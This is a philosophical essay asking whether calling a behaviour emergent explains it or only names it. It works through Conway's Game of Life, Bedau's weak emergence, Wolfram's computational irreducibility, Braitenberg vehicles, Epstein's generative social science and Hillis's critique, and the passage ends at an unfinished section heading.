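# Does emergence explain complex behaviour or only name it?

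## The question and the terms it needs

Emergence is the appearance, in a system of many interacting parts, of behaviour that none of the parts shows alone. Ant colonies, flocks of birds, tornadoes and traffic jams are the usual examples. George Henry Lewes first used the word for a philosophical position in 1875. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* says the idea reached its most developed early form in the 1920s, then declined as quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry wore away the boundaries between neighbouring sciences. It came back in the 1970s, when scientists began to discover and build complex systems in large numbers. When people call a behaviour emergent, they often mean to explain it, as when they say that a flock turns as one because flocking is emergent. People disagree about whether this explains anything. The disagreement is easiest to see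 by comparing a machine that people understand by taking it apart with a game that they seem unable to understand that way.

### A clock and a game

Hobbes, in *De Cive* (1651), wrote that nobody can know the wheels of a watch well "except it be taken in sunder, and viewed in parts". A pendulum clock bears this out. A falling weight drives a train of gears, and the gears turn the hands. A toothed wheel with a catch, the escapement, lets the gears advance by a fixed amount at each swing and gives the pendulum a small push to keep it going. The pendulum sets the pace. For small swings, the time T of one full swing there and back depends only on the pendulum's length L and the strength of gravity g:

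T = 2π√(L/g)

A clock pendulum 0.994 metres long takes two seconds to swing out and back. Lengthening it by a millimetre makes the clock lose about 43 seconds a day. Someone who has never seen the clock running can work this out on paper.

The game is the Game of Life, which the Cambridge mathematician John Conway invented and Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, made famous. Nobody plays it in the ordinary sense. It is a cellular automaton: a grid of cells, each updated at every step by one fixed rule that depends only on nearby cells. In Life the grid is an endless checkerboard, each cell is either live or dead, and each has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. The whole rule is this:

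- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A live cell with fewer than two live neighbours, or more than three, dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.

All the changes happen at once, and each round is called a tick. "Live" and "dead" are only names for the two states, which could equally be called black and white.

Here is what the rule does to one arrangement of five live cells (O) on an otherwise empty board:

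```
tick 0    tick 1    tick 2    tick 3    tick 4
. O . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . O .   O . O .   . . O .   . O . .   . . O .
O O O .   . O O .   O . O .   . . O O   . . . O
. . . .   . O . .   . O O .   . O O .   . O O O
```

At tick 0, the cell at the top and the cell at the left end of the row of three each have one live neighbour, so they die. The other three live cells each have two or three live neighbours, so they survive. Two dead cells, one at the left of the second row and one just below the middle of the row of three, have exactly three live neighbours and become live. These changes give the pattern at tick 1. Each later tick also removes two cells and adds two. By tick 2 the shape is a shifted mirror image of the original, which geometers call a glide reflection, so Conway named the pattern the glider. At tick 4 the original shape is back, one cell lower and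 one cell further right.

Left undisturbed, the glider will cross the board in a straight line forever. Each cell stays where it is and switches on or off, and none of the five original cells stays live through all four ticks. The pattern moves across the board, although the rule contains nothing about movement or patterns.

Working out four ticks by hand is enough to predict everything a glider will do. The R pentomino, another five-cell shape that looks a little like the letter r, is much harder to predict by hand. Of the twelve ways to join five cells edge to edge, it is the only one that doesn't soon vanish, freeze or fall into a short repeating cycle. Conway followed it for 460 ticks and could not tell whether it would ever stop. Gardner reported in an addendum that Gary Filipski and Brad Morgan of Case Western Reserve University were the first to find the answer. It settles down after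 1,103 ticks, having thrown off six gliders and left behind small patterns that sit still or blink.

Studying the cells separately doesn't help predict how a pattern in Conway's Game of Life will develop, because a live cell on its own dies at the next tick. The philosopher Mark Bedau concludes in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* that anyone who wants to know the fate of the R pentomino, a five-cell starting pattern, has "no option but to observe" it.

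Conway chose the rule for Life because it was unpredictable, though. He experimented for a long time to find a game in which some patterns seem to grow without limit but there is no simple proof that any of them does. Life proves that a simple, fully known rule can have consequences that are very hard to foresee, but it is not evidence of how many natural systems are like that.

### Reduction, analysis and synthesis

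Reduction means explaining what a whole does from its parts, their properties and their interactions. Critics sometimes leave out the interactions and picture a reductionist as someone who studies each ant separately and then cannot explain the colony. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in a notebook page called *Emergent Properties*, answers that reductionists "spend a great deal of time worrying about those interactions".

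Analysis means studying a system by taking it apart, or by deriving its behaviour from its rules without running them. The clock can be studied either way. Hobbes wanted to understand the state as he understood a watch, but since nobody can safely take a state apart, he proposed to consider it as if it were dissolved.

In synthesis, by contrast, the investigator puts parts together, in a simulation or a physical build, and observes what they do. Artificial life, which studies living things by making lifelike ones, works mainly in this way. In *Artificial life*, Bedau divides the field by material into simulations, hardware such as robots, and attempts to make cells from biochemicals. The field's typical computer model has no central controller. The programmer specifies many simple agents and how each responds to its immediate surroundings, then runs the model and watches what the whole population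 does.

Reduction can succeed where analysis fails, and Life is a clear example. Every state of every cell follows from the rule and the starting pattern, so the reduction is complete, yet analysing the R pentomino yields almost nothing. Someone can therefore give up on analysis and turn to synthesis without believing that anything besides the parts is at work.

### Weak and strong emergence

In the broad sense, a whole's behaviour is emergent if it arises from the interaction of parts that lack that behaviour themselves. A clock's timekeeping is emergent by that standard, because no gear or weight keeps time alone, yet nobody finds it puzzling. The philosopher David Chalmers (2002) similarly objects in *Varieties of Emergence* that if emergence required only properties the parts lack, filing cabinets and decks of cards would qualify.

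In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) named a narrower idea, calling a behaviour weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and rules but simulation is the only way to derive it. Simulation here means working through the changes in every part, step by step. A behaviour doesn't qualify if there is a shortcut, such as the pendulum formula, which gives the time a million swings will take without tracing any of them. One of Bedau's examples is the end of the R pentomino's growth.

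The glider is a less secure example of weak emergence than its fame suggests. A lone glider moves one cell down and one cell right every four ticks, so anyone who has worked through the first four can say at once that after four million it will be a million cells lower and a million further right. Its position is therefore not weakly emergent in Bedau's strict sense. Chalmers does count the formation of gliders as weakly emergent, but he uses the phrase for whatever is unexpected given the rules, which is a looser test because the result depends on who is doing the expecting. Bedau's sense is the one that matters here, because it involves a definite claim about what analysis can achieve.

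Strong emergence is behaviour that does not follow from the parts and their laws even in principle. If it exists, physics needs additional basic laws to cover it. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. Bedau finds no evidence that strong emergence plays any part in contemporary science.

Their disagreement is about what the world contains. The dispute over whether emergence explains anything concerns weak emergence, where nobody denies that the parts determine the whole. Anyone who starts with the R pentomino and applies the rule correctly will reach the same debris at tick 1,103. People disagree about whether someone who has watched that run understands the outcome any better after calling it emergent.

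### Four things to want from an explanation

Whether emergence explains complex behaviour or only names it depends on what an explanation should provide. There are at least four candidates. An explanation of a clock provides all of them together, so there is no need to distinguish them in that case.

Explaining something can mean being able to predict it. *Explanation*, by the philosopher James Woodward, describes Carl Hempel's account, the most influential of the mid-twentieth century, in which to explain an event is to deduce it from one or more laws of nature, usually together with facts about the case. For example, the pendulum formula and the length of the rod give the clock's rate. A simulation also counts as an explanation if the rule of Life can serve as a law, because the rule and the starting pattern together entail the debris at tick 1,103. Anyone who finds the simulation unsatisfying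 as an explanation wants something more than prediction.

By Woodward's own, stricter test (1997), a good explanation shows that the outcome was to be expected and also how it would have changed if the conditions had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* retells an old example in which a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The generalisation that men who take these pills do not become pregnant predicts this outcome but does not explain it, since he would not have become pregnant without the pills either. The changes Woodward has in mind are like those made in a well-run experiment. Hitchcock and Woodward require that an intervention affect the outcome only through the factor that the experimenter changes.

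Lengthening the clock's pendulum by a millimetre makes it lose 43 seconds a day, while repainting the case doesn't affect its timekeeping. Much of the value of knowing a mechanism (the parts, operations and organisation that produce a behaviour) is that it lets us predict the effects of such changes. With the R pentomino, we can find the effect of changing a cell by running the game again. But in Life a single altered cell can change everything that follows, so seeing the effect of one change may be little help in predicting the effect of another.

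Other people want a shorter description. Michael Strevens's theory, also covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would explain a broken window by starting with every physical influence on it and discarding those that affected how it broke but not whether it broke. Strevens cares more about relevance than brevity, but the account does get shorter. Some philosophers of mechanism want more detail. Carl Craver regards the original Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse as a mere sketch of a mechanism, because it gave a role to channels opening and closing in the cell membrane without specifying the molecules that open and close them. In Life, "a glider here, heading down and to the right" is the kind of short description that Strevens's procedure might yield. It replaces a list of every cell at every tick, and predictions made from it are correct as long as nothing gets in the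 glider's way.

Builders want guidance on which parts, under which rules, will produce the behaviour they are after. Clockmakers who noticed that their clocks ran slow in summer traced the fault to the pendulum rod, which expands in the heat, and so learned what to correct. In 1721 George Graham replaced the bob with a container of mercury, and the mercury's rising level made up for the lengthening rod. Conway had no comparable guidance and had to search by trial. The computer designer Danny Hillis demanded such guidance in a 1988 essay on intelligence as an emergent behaviour.

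Chalmers (1990), in *Thoughts on emergence*, an early posting to an internet discussion group, gives a definition that makes the demand awkward. He defines emergence as what happens when a designed system turns out to have interesting properties that lie outside the designer's goals. On that definition, a property would stop being emergent once a builder learned to produce it on purpose.

Outside clockwork, these four goods often come separately, and the parties to the dispute differ partly because they want different ones. Defenders of synthesis point out that running a system can give a correct prediction, and that running it again can answer what-if questions. Their critics want guidance and some insight into why the system works. On a third view, calling a behaviour emergent is worthwhile when the label comes with a shorter description that still predicts the behaviour. Such a description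 can turn out to be wrong, so this view treats emergence as a testable claim.

Suppose we know all the parts and rules of a system, but nobody has managed to derive its behaviour except by running it. An investigator builds or simulates the system, sees the behaviour appear and calls it emergent. Has the investigator explained the behaviour, or only named something that still needs explaining? If this is an explanation, which of these standards does it meet: prediction, answers to what-if questions, a shorter description, or guidance for building?

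## The case for simulating and building when reduction fails

People who think that simulating or building a system can explain its behaviour usually give one of two reasons. Some hold that certain behaviour can be derived from the rules only by running them, so a run is the best derivation anyone will ever have. Others hold that building a system teaches people things that taking one apart does not. When either group complains that reduction has failed, they usually mean that analysis has failed.

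### Knowing the laws is not enough

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson argued against the snobbery of some physicists, who reasoned that if everything obeys the same few laws, only the people who study those laws do fundamental work and everyone else applies it. Anderson "fully" accepted reductionism, the view that everything obeys the same laws. He rejected the further assumption that anyone who knows the laws can start from them and reconstruct the universe, which he called the constructionist hypothesis.

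Anderson's simplest example is ammonia, a molecule shaped like a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen end is electrically negative and the hydrogen end positive. This puzzled him as a student, because a professor was proving that nothing in an unchanging state can be lopsided in this way. The proof is correct, and it depends on the laws of physics treating a direction and its opposite alike. But the nitrogen atom slips through the triangle of hydrogens and back about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out. The only unchanging state is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its inverse, and that mixture is not lopsided.

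Heavier molecules turn inside out more slowly. Hydrogen phosphide, which weighs twice as much as ammonia, does it a tenth as often, and a sugar molecule of some 40 atoms never does. A crystal with a positive and a negative end could flip in principle, but not within the age of the universe. So a physicist could correctly derive from the laws that unchanging states are never lopsided, yet learn almost nothing about sugar or crystals. Physicists got the useful idea, that the molecule has a definite shape, from chemistry and everyday intuition. Superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in some very cold metals, took longer to explain. By Anderson's count, physicists had every law they needed for 30 years before anyone did.

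Anderson, though, expected synthesis, or working upwards from the laws to the whole, to be "all but impossible". He thought analysis far more fruitful and did not expect much help from computers. To derive the football shape of some atomic nuclei from the laws, he wrote, one would have to "solve a problem with infinitely many bodies" and then apply the answer to a nucleus that has a few dozen or a few hundred. The theory that finally explained superconductivity came from people working on paper with new concepts. Anderson's examples are good evidence that knowing the laws is not enough, but his physicists were missing a concept, which a simulation would not obviously have given them.

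### Why some systems may have no shortcut

Anderson's physicists succeeded after 30 years, but the physicist Stephen Wolfram (1985) argued in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that for some systems no amount of time or ingenuity would help. He called a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes.

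The motion of a lone glider is a reducible process. Dividing t by four is enough to work out where the glider will be after t ticks, whereas running the game takes all t ticks. Adding a digit to t makes the division slightly longer and the run about ten times longer. An irreducible process has no such shortcut.

Wolfram's argument that such processes exist depends on universal computers, which can carry out any computation given the right program. An ordinary laptop is one, apart from its limited memory, and so is Life. Conway proved that gliders can serve as signals, and that patterns which fire or destroy gliders can act as the AND, OR and NOT gates used to build computers. With a large enough starting pattern, Life can run any program.

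No general predictor for Life can take every starting pattern and every number t and work out the board at tick t in far fewer than t steps. Such a predictor would be a program, so some Life pattern could run it. A programmer could then design a pattern that runs the predictor on itself, reads the forecast for one cell, and puts that cell in the opposite state at tick t. If the predictor is fast, the pattern has time to do this and the forecast is wrong. If the pattern does not have time, the predictor is not much of a shortcut. Wolfram makes the same point in *A New Kind of Science* when he writes that anything that could systematically outrun a universal system would "also have to be able to outrun itself". Alan Turing used the same kind of self-reference in 1936 to prove that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

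The definition says "substantially" fewer steps because an engineer can always build a machine that does two of another machine's steps in one. But simulation cannot answer every question about the indefinite future. No procedure can tell, for every Life pattern, whether it will keep growing forever, and no fixed number of ticks is enough to settle every case.

All this concerns general methods, as Wolfram said. Life is universal, but the glider still has a shortcut, so universality doesn't settle whether a particular pattern has one. The result is also weaker on a finite board. A board of N cells has only 2ᴺ possible arrangements, so the game must start repeating within 2ᴺ ticks. Wolfram's view that nobody can find the outcome much faster than that rests on a conjecture, which most computer scientists believe, that some problems a computer can solve with modest memory need a very large amount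 of time.

How much of nature is irreducible in this way is a separate question. Physicists know how to make universal computers out of electric circuits, networks of chemical reactions, and gases of hard spheres bouncing off obstacles. Wolfram conceded in 1985 that these constructions are "arcane", and that irreducible problems would be rare if they occurred only there, but his thesis was that they are common. *Uncomputability and physical law* (2013) gives him some support, saying that it is hard to name an extended system with nonlinear interactions that could not act as a universal computer, "given proper initial conditions and inputs". That proviso matters a good deal, because the air in a room, for example, has not been set up as a computer. Wolfram's later Principle of Computational Equivalence would remove the proviso. It holds that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously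 simple carries out computations as sophisticated as any other's, and so has no general shortcut. This is a bold conjecture, and the proof that a system cannot be outrun covers only systems shown to be universal.

### Five cells and 1,103 ticks

The R pentomino is a good place to see how far the proof reaches. Here are its first four ticks:

```
tick 0    tick 1    tick 2    tick 3    tick 4
. . . .   . . . .   . . O .   . O O .   . O . O
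. . O O   . O O O   . O O .   . O O O   O . . O
. O O .   . O . .   O . . O   O . . O   O . . O
. . O .   . O O .   . O O .   . O O .   . O O .
```

At tick 0 the cell in the middle of the shape has four live neighbours, so it dies, while the other four survive. The two dead cells above and below the leftmost cell each have exactly three live neighbours, so they become live. Over the first four ticks the number of live cells goes from 5 to 6, 7, 9 and then 8, and no shape has repeated. Four ticks were enough to predict what the glider would do, but they aren't enough to predict what this shape will do.

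Bedau reports that by tick 100 the R pentomino has produced five stable square blocks, a short row of cells that blinks, one glider and some unstable clusters. Fifty ticks later there are three blocks and two gliders. Some Life patterns grow forever, such as the glider gun, which emits a new glider at regular intervals, and the R pentomino could turn into something similar. The outcome is clear only at tick 1,103, when the debris is confined to an area 51 cells by 109 and the gliders are flying away with nothing in their path, which makes prediction easy again.

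Bedau counts the end of this growth as weakly emergent. By his exact definition, that means it can be derived from the rule and the starting pattern, but only by simulation.

On this definition, whether a behaviour is emergent depends on which derivations exist, not on what anybody knows or expects. Bedau imagines a calculator of the kind Laplace described, with powers far beyond ours. She would run the R pentomino much faster than we can, but "she would still need to simulate", so its fate would be as emergent for her as for us. This is Bedau's answer to anyone who suspects that "emergent" only means "surprising to me". It also makes a claim of emergence risky, because a single derivation that avoids simulation would refute it.

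Bedau admits that he knows of no proof that the R pentomino passes the test, and adds that "for all I know there is no such proof". His support is empirical. Many people have studied Life, and nobody has reported a way to work out the R pentomino's fate without running it. The theorem about universal computers does not help here, because it rules out a method that works for every pattern, and the R pentomino is only one pattern. Single cases also raise a problem, because a program that only prints "1,103" gives the right answer in one step. Nobody could have known to write that program without running the game, but that is a fact about what people know, which Bedau wanted to keep out of the definition. The word "simulation" also needs some care, because some programs run many Life patterns much faster than tick by tick.

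If we grant the claim, has someone who runs the game explained the outcome? Bedau's *Emergent Models of Supple Dynamics in Life and Mind* (1997) gives a qualified yes, using a model of flocking. Craig Reynolds programmed simulated birds, called boids, to follow three rules: keep a minimum distance from nearby boids, match their speed and direction, and steer towards the middle of them. No boid has any information about the flock as a whole. On screen, the boids gather into a flock, follow walls, split around a column and rejoin on the far side. Bedau compares this with the spaceship battles in the *Star Wars* films, which by his account programmers scripted frame by frame, so that adding a single ship might mean adjusting all the others.

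Bedau says the three rules and the boids' starting positions explain what the flock does because they determine it. But he warns that "one must not expect too much from these explanations". They are full of accidental details about where each boid happened to be. They may also be too long for anyone to grasp, and they may hide a simpler account that would cover many different systems. A simulation may meet Hempel's standard for explanation, but it is about as bad as an explanation can be at describing the behaviour briefly.

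Simulations are more useful in large numbers. In most cases nobody can tell by looking at a random scatter of live cells whether it will soon produce a glider. One of Bedau's examples has a glider forming by tick 26, while another has produced none by tick 115. But someone who runs thousands of random boards can measure how often this happens, and will find that most of them produce a glider quickly. People found this small statistical law of Life by watching simulations, and it is both short and predictive.

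### Studying life as it could be

The computer scientist Christopher Langton valued simulation for its own sake, not just as a last resort. *Artificial Life*, his manifesto for the field of that name, starts from the problem that biology has only one example of life to study. All known life shares a common ancestry and the same carbon chemistry, so biologists have trouble telling which of its features any living thing would need and which are accidents of history on Earth. Taking more organisms apart will not help, because they all share that ancestry, and extraterrestrial life is unlikely to become available for study. Langton proposed making other examples, mostly in computers, to study "life-as-it-could-be" alongside life as we know it. He compared this with chemistry, where researchers learned a great deal by making compounds that do not occur in nature. He wanted this approach to complement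 dissection, not replace it.

His best example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the 1940s what would let a machine reproduce itself. Von Neumann imagined a machine floating on a pond among loose parts. Given a description of any machine, it finds the parts and builds that machine. Given a description of itself, it builds a copy, but the copy has no description inside it and so cannot reproduce. Von Neumann therefore added a device that duplicates the description and puts the duplicate in the copy. The machine now uses its description in two ways, following it as instructions and copying it without interpreting it. Von Neumann later worked out a version as a cellular automaton in which each cell has 29 possible states. Biologists have since found that cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it for their offspring.

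Von Neumann reached this impressive result, which dissection had not supplied, by asking what a builder would have to put in and reasoning on paper about why a simpler design would fail. He ran no simulation, so the result supports thinking like a builder more than it supports simulating. He also acknowledged that by taking the parts as given, one has "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half, which is how real parts could be made of atoms and molecules. Langton replies that the interesting half is lost if one asks how life arose from chemistry, but kept if one asks how simple parts of any kind could behave like living things.

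A model by Norman Packard, which Bedau describes at length, is a better example of learning something by running the system. Simulated creatures wander over a grid looking for food, and their genes determine how they respond to their surroundings. The genes mutate when the creatures reproduce. In one version, each creature also carries a gene that sets its own mutation rate and can itself mutate. Bedau and a colleague, Robert Seymour, wanted to know whether evolution would produce a good rate. With too little mutation, the population can't improve on the genes it has, and with too much, it loses the ones that work. Earlier runs suggested that the best balance lay at rates between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. The rates drifted randomly when Bedau and Seymour switched off natural selection on the mutation-rate gene, but with selection on, they moved into that range and stayed there.

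The experimenters then ran a sharper test. If balance was the right explanation, destroying everything the population had learned should make novelty valuable again and push the mutation rates up. At step 333,333 they scrambled every creature's behavioural genes. Uneaten food piled up and the average mutation rate rose steeply, then both returned to their earlier levels as the population relearned how to feed itself. The experimenters had a hypothesis about why the rates settled where they did, changed one thing, and got the effect they predicted. This does much more than label the behaviour emergent, and it is close to what Woodward asks of an explanation. Nobody could scramble the genes of every animal in a real population so quickly. But the experiment explained only the model, and living things might set their mutation rates in some other way.

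Langton concluded from work of this kind that much of the complicated behaviour in nature may have simple causes, since simple parts can produce very complicated behaviour. That is a reasonable guess, but a model can establish only that such causes are possible. He also thought that most things in nature probably have "no simpler description than the generative mechanisms themselves". Yet he says this just after discussing the equations of fluid flow, which seem to be a simpler description, since they predict how water moves without reference to molecules. He answers that such equations describe the flow but do not explain it, because the water is not calculating them. On this view, explaining behaviour means giving its mechanism, so even a formula that predicts the behaviour perfectly may not explain it.

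### Uphill analysis, downhill invention

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg gave those who favour building their best-known slogan. He had spent years counting nerve fibres in flies and synapses in mice, and came to see some structures in animal brains as "pieces of computing machinery", according to the textbook chapter *Braitenberg Vehicles*. In *Vehicles* (1984) he imagined 14 little machines, each a bit more elaborate than the last. They are thought experiments, but Shalizi notes in *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy* that all of them could be built, and that engineers had made some very similar devices by the 1950s.

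One of the simplest has a light sensor at each front corner and a motor for each of two wheels at the back. A wire connects the left sensor to the left motor, and another connects the right sensor to the right motor. More light makes a motor run faster. Put a lamp ahead of the vehicle and off to its left. The left sensor is nearer the lamp, so the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings to the right. For wheels a distance w apart, the rate of turning is

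turning rate = (left speed − right speed) / w

If the wheels are 10 centimetres apart and the left one moves at 12 centimetres a second while the right one moves at 8, the vehicle turns right at 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) a second. As it turns away from the lamp, both sensors get less light, so it slows down and spends most of its time in dim places. Braitenberg remarks that anyone watching would call it a coward.

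If the wires are crossed, so that each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side, the same lamp makes the right wheel turn faster. The vehicle turns towards the light at the same 23 degrees a second, speeds up as the light gets stronger, and runs into the lamp. It looks aggressive. The two vehicles differ only in where two wires go, but someone who had only seen them in action might well suppose that they had quite different things inside them, perhaps something like a temperament.

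Braitenberg called this the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. His reason, quoted in *Emergent complexity* (Chialvo, 2008), is that an inventor deduces directly from a design what it will do, while someone who starts from the behaviour has to search among the many designs that might account for it. As a result, he adds, "when we analyze a mechanism, we tend to overestimate its complexity."

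This is compatible with Wolfram's view that getting from the rules to the behaviour can be as hard as any computation, because Braitenberg's path is direct but can be long. An inventor can always run the machine to see what it does, just as someone who knows the rule of Life can run it for 1,103 ticks. The vehicles with two sensors don't need to be run, since a few lines of arithmetic predict what they do, so nothing about them is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. They are hard to understand only when someone has to guess the wiring from outside, as brain scientists do.

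Marom, Meir, Braun and colleagues (2009), in *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, built a vehicle of this type to test analysis on a design they already knew. It was a Lego robot with two ultrasonic eyes, which sent signals to a network of living brain cells in a dish. A program noted the order in which eight of the cells first fired, used that order to work out which eye had the nearer obstacle, and steered the robot away. In a run of 1,500 seconds the robot avoided every obstacle. The team then played the part of a physiologist who does not know the design and suspects that the information lies in how much the whole network fires, regardless of which cells fire. They counted the total number of spikes in five-millisecond slices over a tenth of a second and gave the counts to a standard classification program, which picked the correct eye about 90 per cent of the time.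 The team remarks that many physiologists would be happy with that result, but the theory is wrong, because the robot was steered by the order in which the cells fired.

Changing the order in which the cells fired, while keeping the totals the same, would have exposed the mistake. The totals would still point to the correct eye, but the robot would start hitting walls. So the robot does not show that the uphill route is impossible. It does show that a theory can predict well and still be wrong about the mechanism, and that an investigator who only records may not find out.

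### Growing a pattern to explain it

The social scientist Joshua Epstein (1999) turned the builders' preference into a rule. To study some large-scale pattern in society, he proposed, put a population of varied, independent agents into a simulated space, let them interact by simple local rules, and see whether the pattern appears. Simulations of this sort have produced economies in which a few agents end up with most of the wealth, and populations of firms in which most are small and a few are huge, much as in real economies. Epstein's motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it." He also wrote it in logical notation, with G for "someone has grown it" and E for "someone has explained it":

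∀x (¬Gx → ¬Ex)

For every pattern x, if nobody has grown x, nobody has explained x.

His main criticism was of a style of explanation common in economics. An economist shows that an arrangement is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody in it has a reason to change their behaviour, and takes this to explain why the arrangement exists. Epstein objects that people have to get there first. Perhaps no plausible sequence of decisions leads to the equilibrium, or it would take ten thousand years to reach. He thinks an explanation should show how people with limited foresight, who see only what is near them, could arrive at the arrangement in a reasonable time. This seems a fair demand, and a proof that an equilibrium exists may well not meet it.

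Chialvo discusses an ant model, introduced by Mark Millonas, that shows what growing a pattern can add. Simulated ants move around a grid. At every step, each ant moves to one of the eight neighbouring squares, preferring those that smell of other ants, and leaves a little scent that slowly evaporates. The model has no rule for making trails. When there are few ants, they wander at random, but above a certain density most of them walk along well-marked trails. They also wander if their sense of smell is too weak, and if it is too strong they bunch up and stop moving. The simulation shows that following scent is enough to produce trails, without any special instinct for making them. Analysis contributed too, since a calculation on paper predicted roughly where wandering would give way to trails.

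Epstein's formula makes growing a pattern necessary for explaining it, but a model can grow a pattern without explaining it. A successful model has generative sufficiency, which means that its rules are enough to produce the pattern, though other rules might be enough as well. The formula is still a strong claim, because it disqualifies every explanation of a social pattern that nobody has simulated or could simulate. The philosopher Daniel Little called his 2016 essay on Epstein's position *ABM fundamentalism*, after the initials of agent-based modelling.

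More recently, modellers have begun to use computers to work backwards from a pattern to rules that could produce it. *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) describes a method in which the modeller supplies only the target pattern and the elementary pieces from which rules can be made. The program combines the pieces into rules, runs agents that follow them, and breeds new rules from those that come closest to the target. With enough trials, it can find a rule that produces the pattern. The modeller still has to study real people to find out whether they follow that rule or a different one with the same result.

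## The objection that emergence names what it should explain

Samuel Alexander, a leading figure in British Emergentism according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Alexander*, did not think emergence explained anything. The movement held that mind emerges from matter. In *Space, Time, and Deity*, Alexander (1920) described a world of levels, with space and time at the bottom. When a new quality such as life or mind emerges from a lower level, whatever has that quality belongs to a new order and follows its own special laws. He thought scientists could record that this happens but should accept it with "natural piety", a phrase from Wordsworth, because it "admits no explanation". The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan borrowed "natural piety" from Alexander in *Lecture I. Emergence*, which opens a series on how evolution occasionally produces "something genuinely new".

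Alexander held that some qualities have no explanation. This is a claim about the world and might be false, but he was not passing off a label as an explanation.

### Emergent relative to what?

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that it makes sense to ask whether a property is emergent only after specifying what counts as a part, which facts about the parts may be used, and which theory is available.

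Whether a property of a whole can be worked out from its parts depends on what counts as a part and which facts about the parts may be used. Adding up the volumes of the bricks in a wall gives the volume of the wall, but adding up the volumes of its molecules does not. Two 1.5-volt batteries give 3 volts when connected end to end and 1.5 volts when connected side by side, so their separate voltages don't determine the total. But if every fact about the parts may be used, nothing will count as emergent, a point Hempel and Oppenheim took from Kurt Grelling. One of the properties of hydrogen is that it forms a transparent liquid when it combines with oxygen, so a complete list of hydrogen's properties already includes the transparency of water.

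The available theory matters just as much. Copper and zinc standing in sulphuric acid will drive a current through a wire that joins them. This is baffling until one learns the laws about batteries, and then it is routine. Even deriving the weight of a water molecule from the weights of its atoms requires a law that weights add up. People learned that law from experience, and relativity has since shown that it is very slightly wrong.

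Hempel and Oppenheim therefore defined emergence as a relation. A property W of a whole is emergent relative to a theory T, a choice of parts P and a list G of permitted properties if

T + (description of the parts P in terms of G) ⊬ W

where ⊬ means "does not entail". On this definition, to call life emergent is to admit that today's physics and chemistry cannot derive certain facts about living things from facts about their molecules. A better theory could change that tomorrow.

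Some emergentists had replied that certain properties could never be predicted before anyone had observed them. The philosopher C. D. Broad thought that chemists could learn the properties of silver chloride only by studying samples of it, and that comparing other compounds with their elements would not help. Hempel and Oppenheim answered with the example of Dmitri Mendeleev, who in 1871 used the periodic pattern of the known elements to predict a new one, germanium, along with several of its properties and those of some of its compounds. Chemists discovered it in 1886. Hempel and Oppenheim also thought natural piety was bad for science, because people who believe that something has no explanation will stop looking for one.

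This is a good answer to Alexander. It shows why the lack of an explanation so far is poor evidence that none exists, though it doesn't prove that everything has one. It works less well against weak emergence. If T is the rule of Life and G covers the cells' positions and starting states, we can deduce the fate of the R pentomino, so it isn't emergent on Hempel and Oppenheim's definition. Bedau would agree that it can be deduced, and claims only that the deduction takes a simulation. Critics of weak emergence therefore have to argue that calling the result emergent adds nothing to what we know, even when the parts plainly determine the whole.

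### Building a mind without understanding one

Hillis (1988), in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, made this objection as someone who wanted to build a thinking machine. He accepted that simple rules can have elaborate results. Snowflakes, whirlpools and boiling points all follow from forces between water molecules that seem much simpler. If intelligence came from neurons in the same way, an engineer could wire up more and more artificial neurons until the network reached some critical size and began to think. Hillis called this "a seductive idea" because the engineer would not have to understand intelligence first, and that understanding was probably a long way off.

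His objection was that the idea alone gives a builder "neither guidance on how to construct such a system nor insight" into why it works. His own example of the snowflake shows this. Someone who knows only that snowflakes are emergent has no reason to expect six arms instead of five. Snowflakes have six because water molecules in ice form a hexagonal lattice. Snow crystals also tend to grow as needles at about −5°C and as flat plates at about −15°C. Both shapes are emergent, so knowing that a crystal is emergent doesn't help predict which shape it will take.

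Hillis also thought the idea was popular because it appealed to people who fear a mechanical explanation of the mind but don't want to deny that the brain is physical. By calling the mind emergent, they can believe that thought has physical causes and still hold that nobody will ever explain it by those causes. For these people, he wrote, our ignorance of how the parts produce the whole is "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul".

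If Hillis was right, the word appealed both to builders who hoped they would not need to understand the mind and to fearful people who hoped that nobody could. He named no examples of either, though, and people can believe something true for a bad reason. His explanation is a reason to be suspicious of the word's popularity, but the case against the word itself rests on its failure to offer guidance or insight.

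Hillis did not reject emergence. He thought that symbolic thought, the step-by-step handling of words and ideas, might emerge from a simpler system underneath it. He illustrated this with what he called a story, not a theory. In the story, apes living about two and a half million years ago imitated each other's sounds. They repeated catchy sequences of sounds, or songs, more often than dull ones, and sometimes two songs merged. So the songs evolved, whether or not they helped the apes. Some songs became associated with particular moods or activities, and an ape that listened carefully could tell that another had found food or was about to attack. Apes that were good at remembering and understanding songs then did better than the rest, and their descendants had bigger brains and perhaps longer childhoods in which to learn. The songs became the knowledge and habits of thought that make up the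 symbolic part of human intelligence.

Intelligence emerges from simpler things in this story too, but Hillis specifies what gets copied, why some copies do better than others, and what the apes gain. He also claims that the songs led to bigger brains, whereas most accounts treat bigger brains as a cause of intelligence. He admits that songs leave no fossils, so his account would be hard to test. Still, it makes claims that could be false, which the bare statement that intelligence is emergent does not. He then turns to what a builder would need to measure, beginning with how much information a mind has to store.

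### How to keep a mouse in a box

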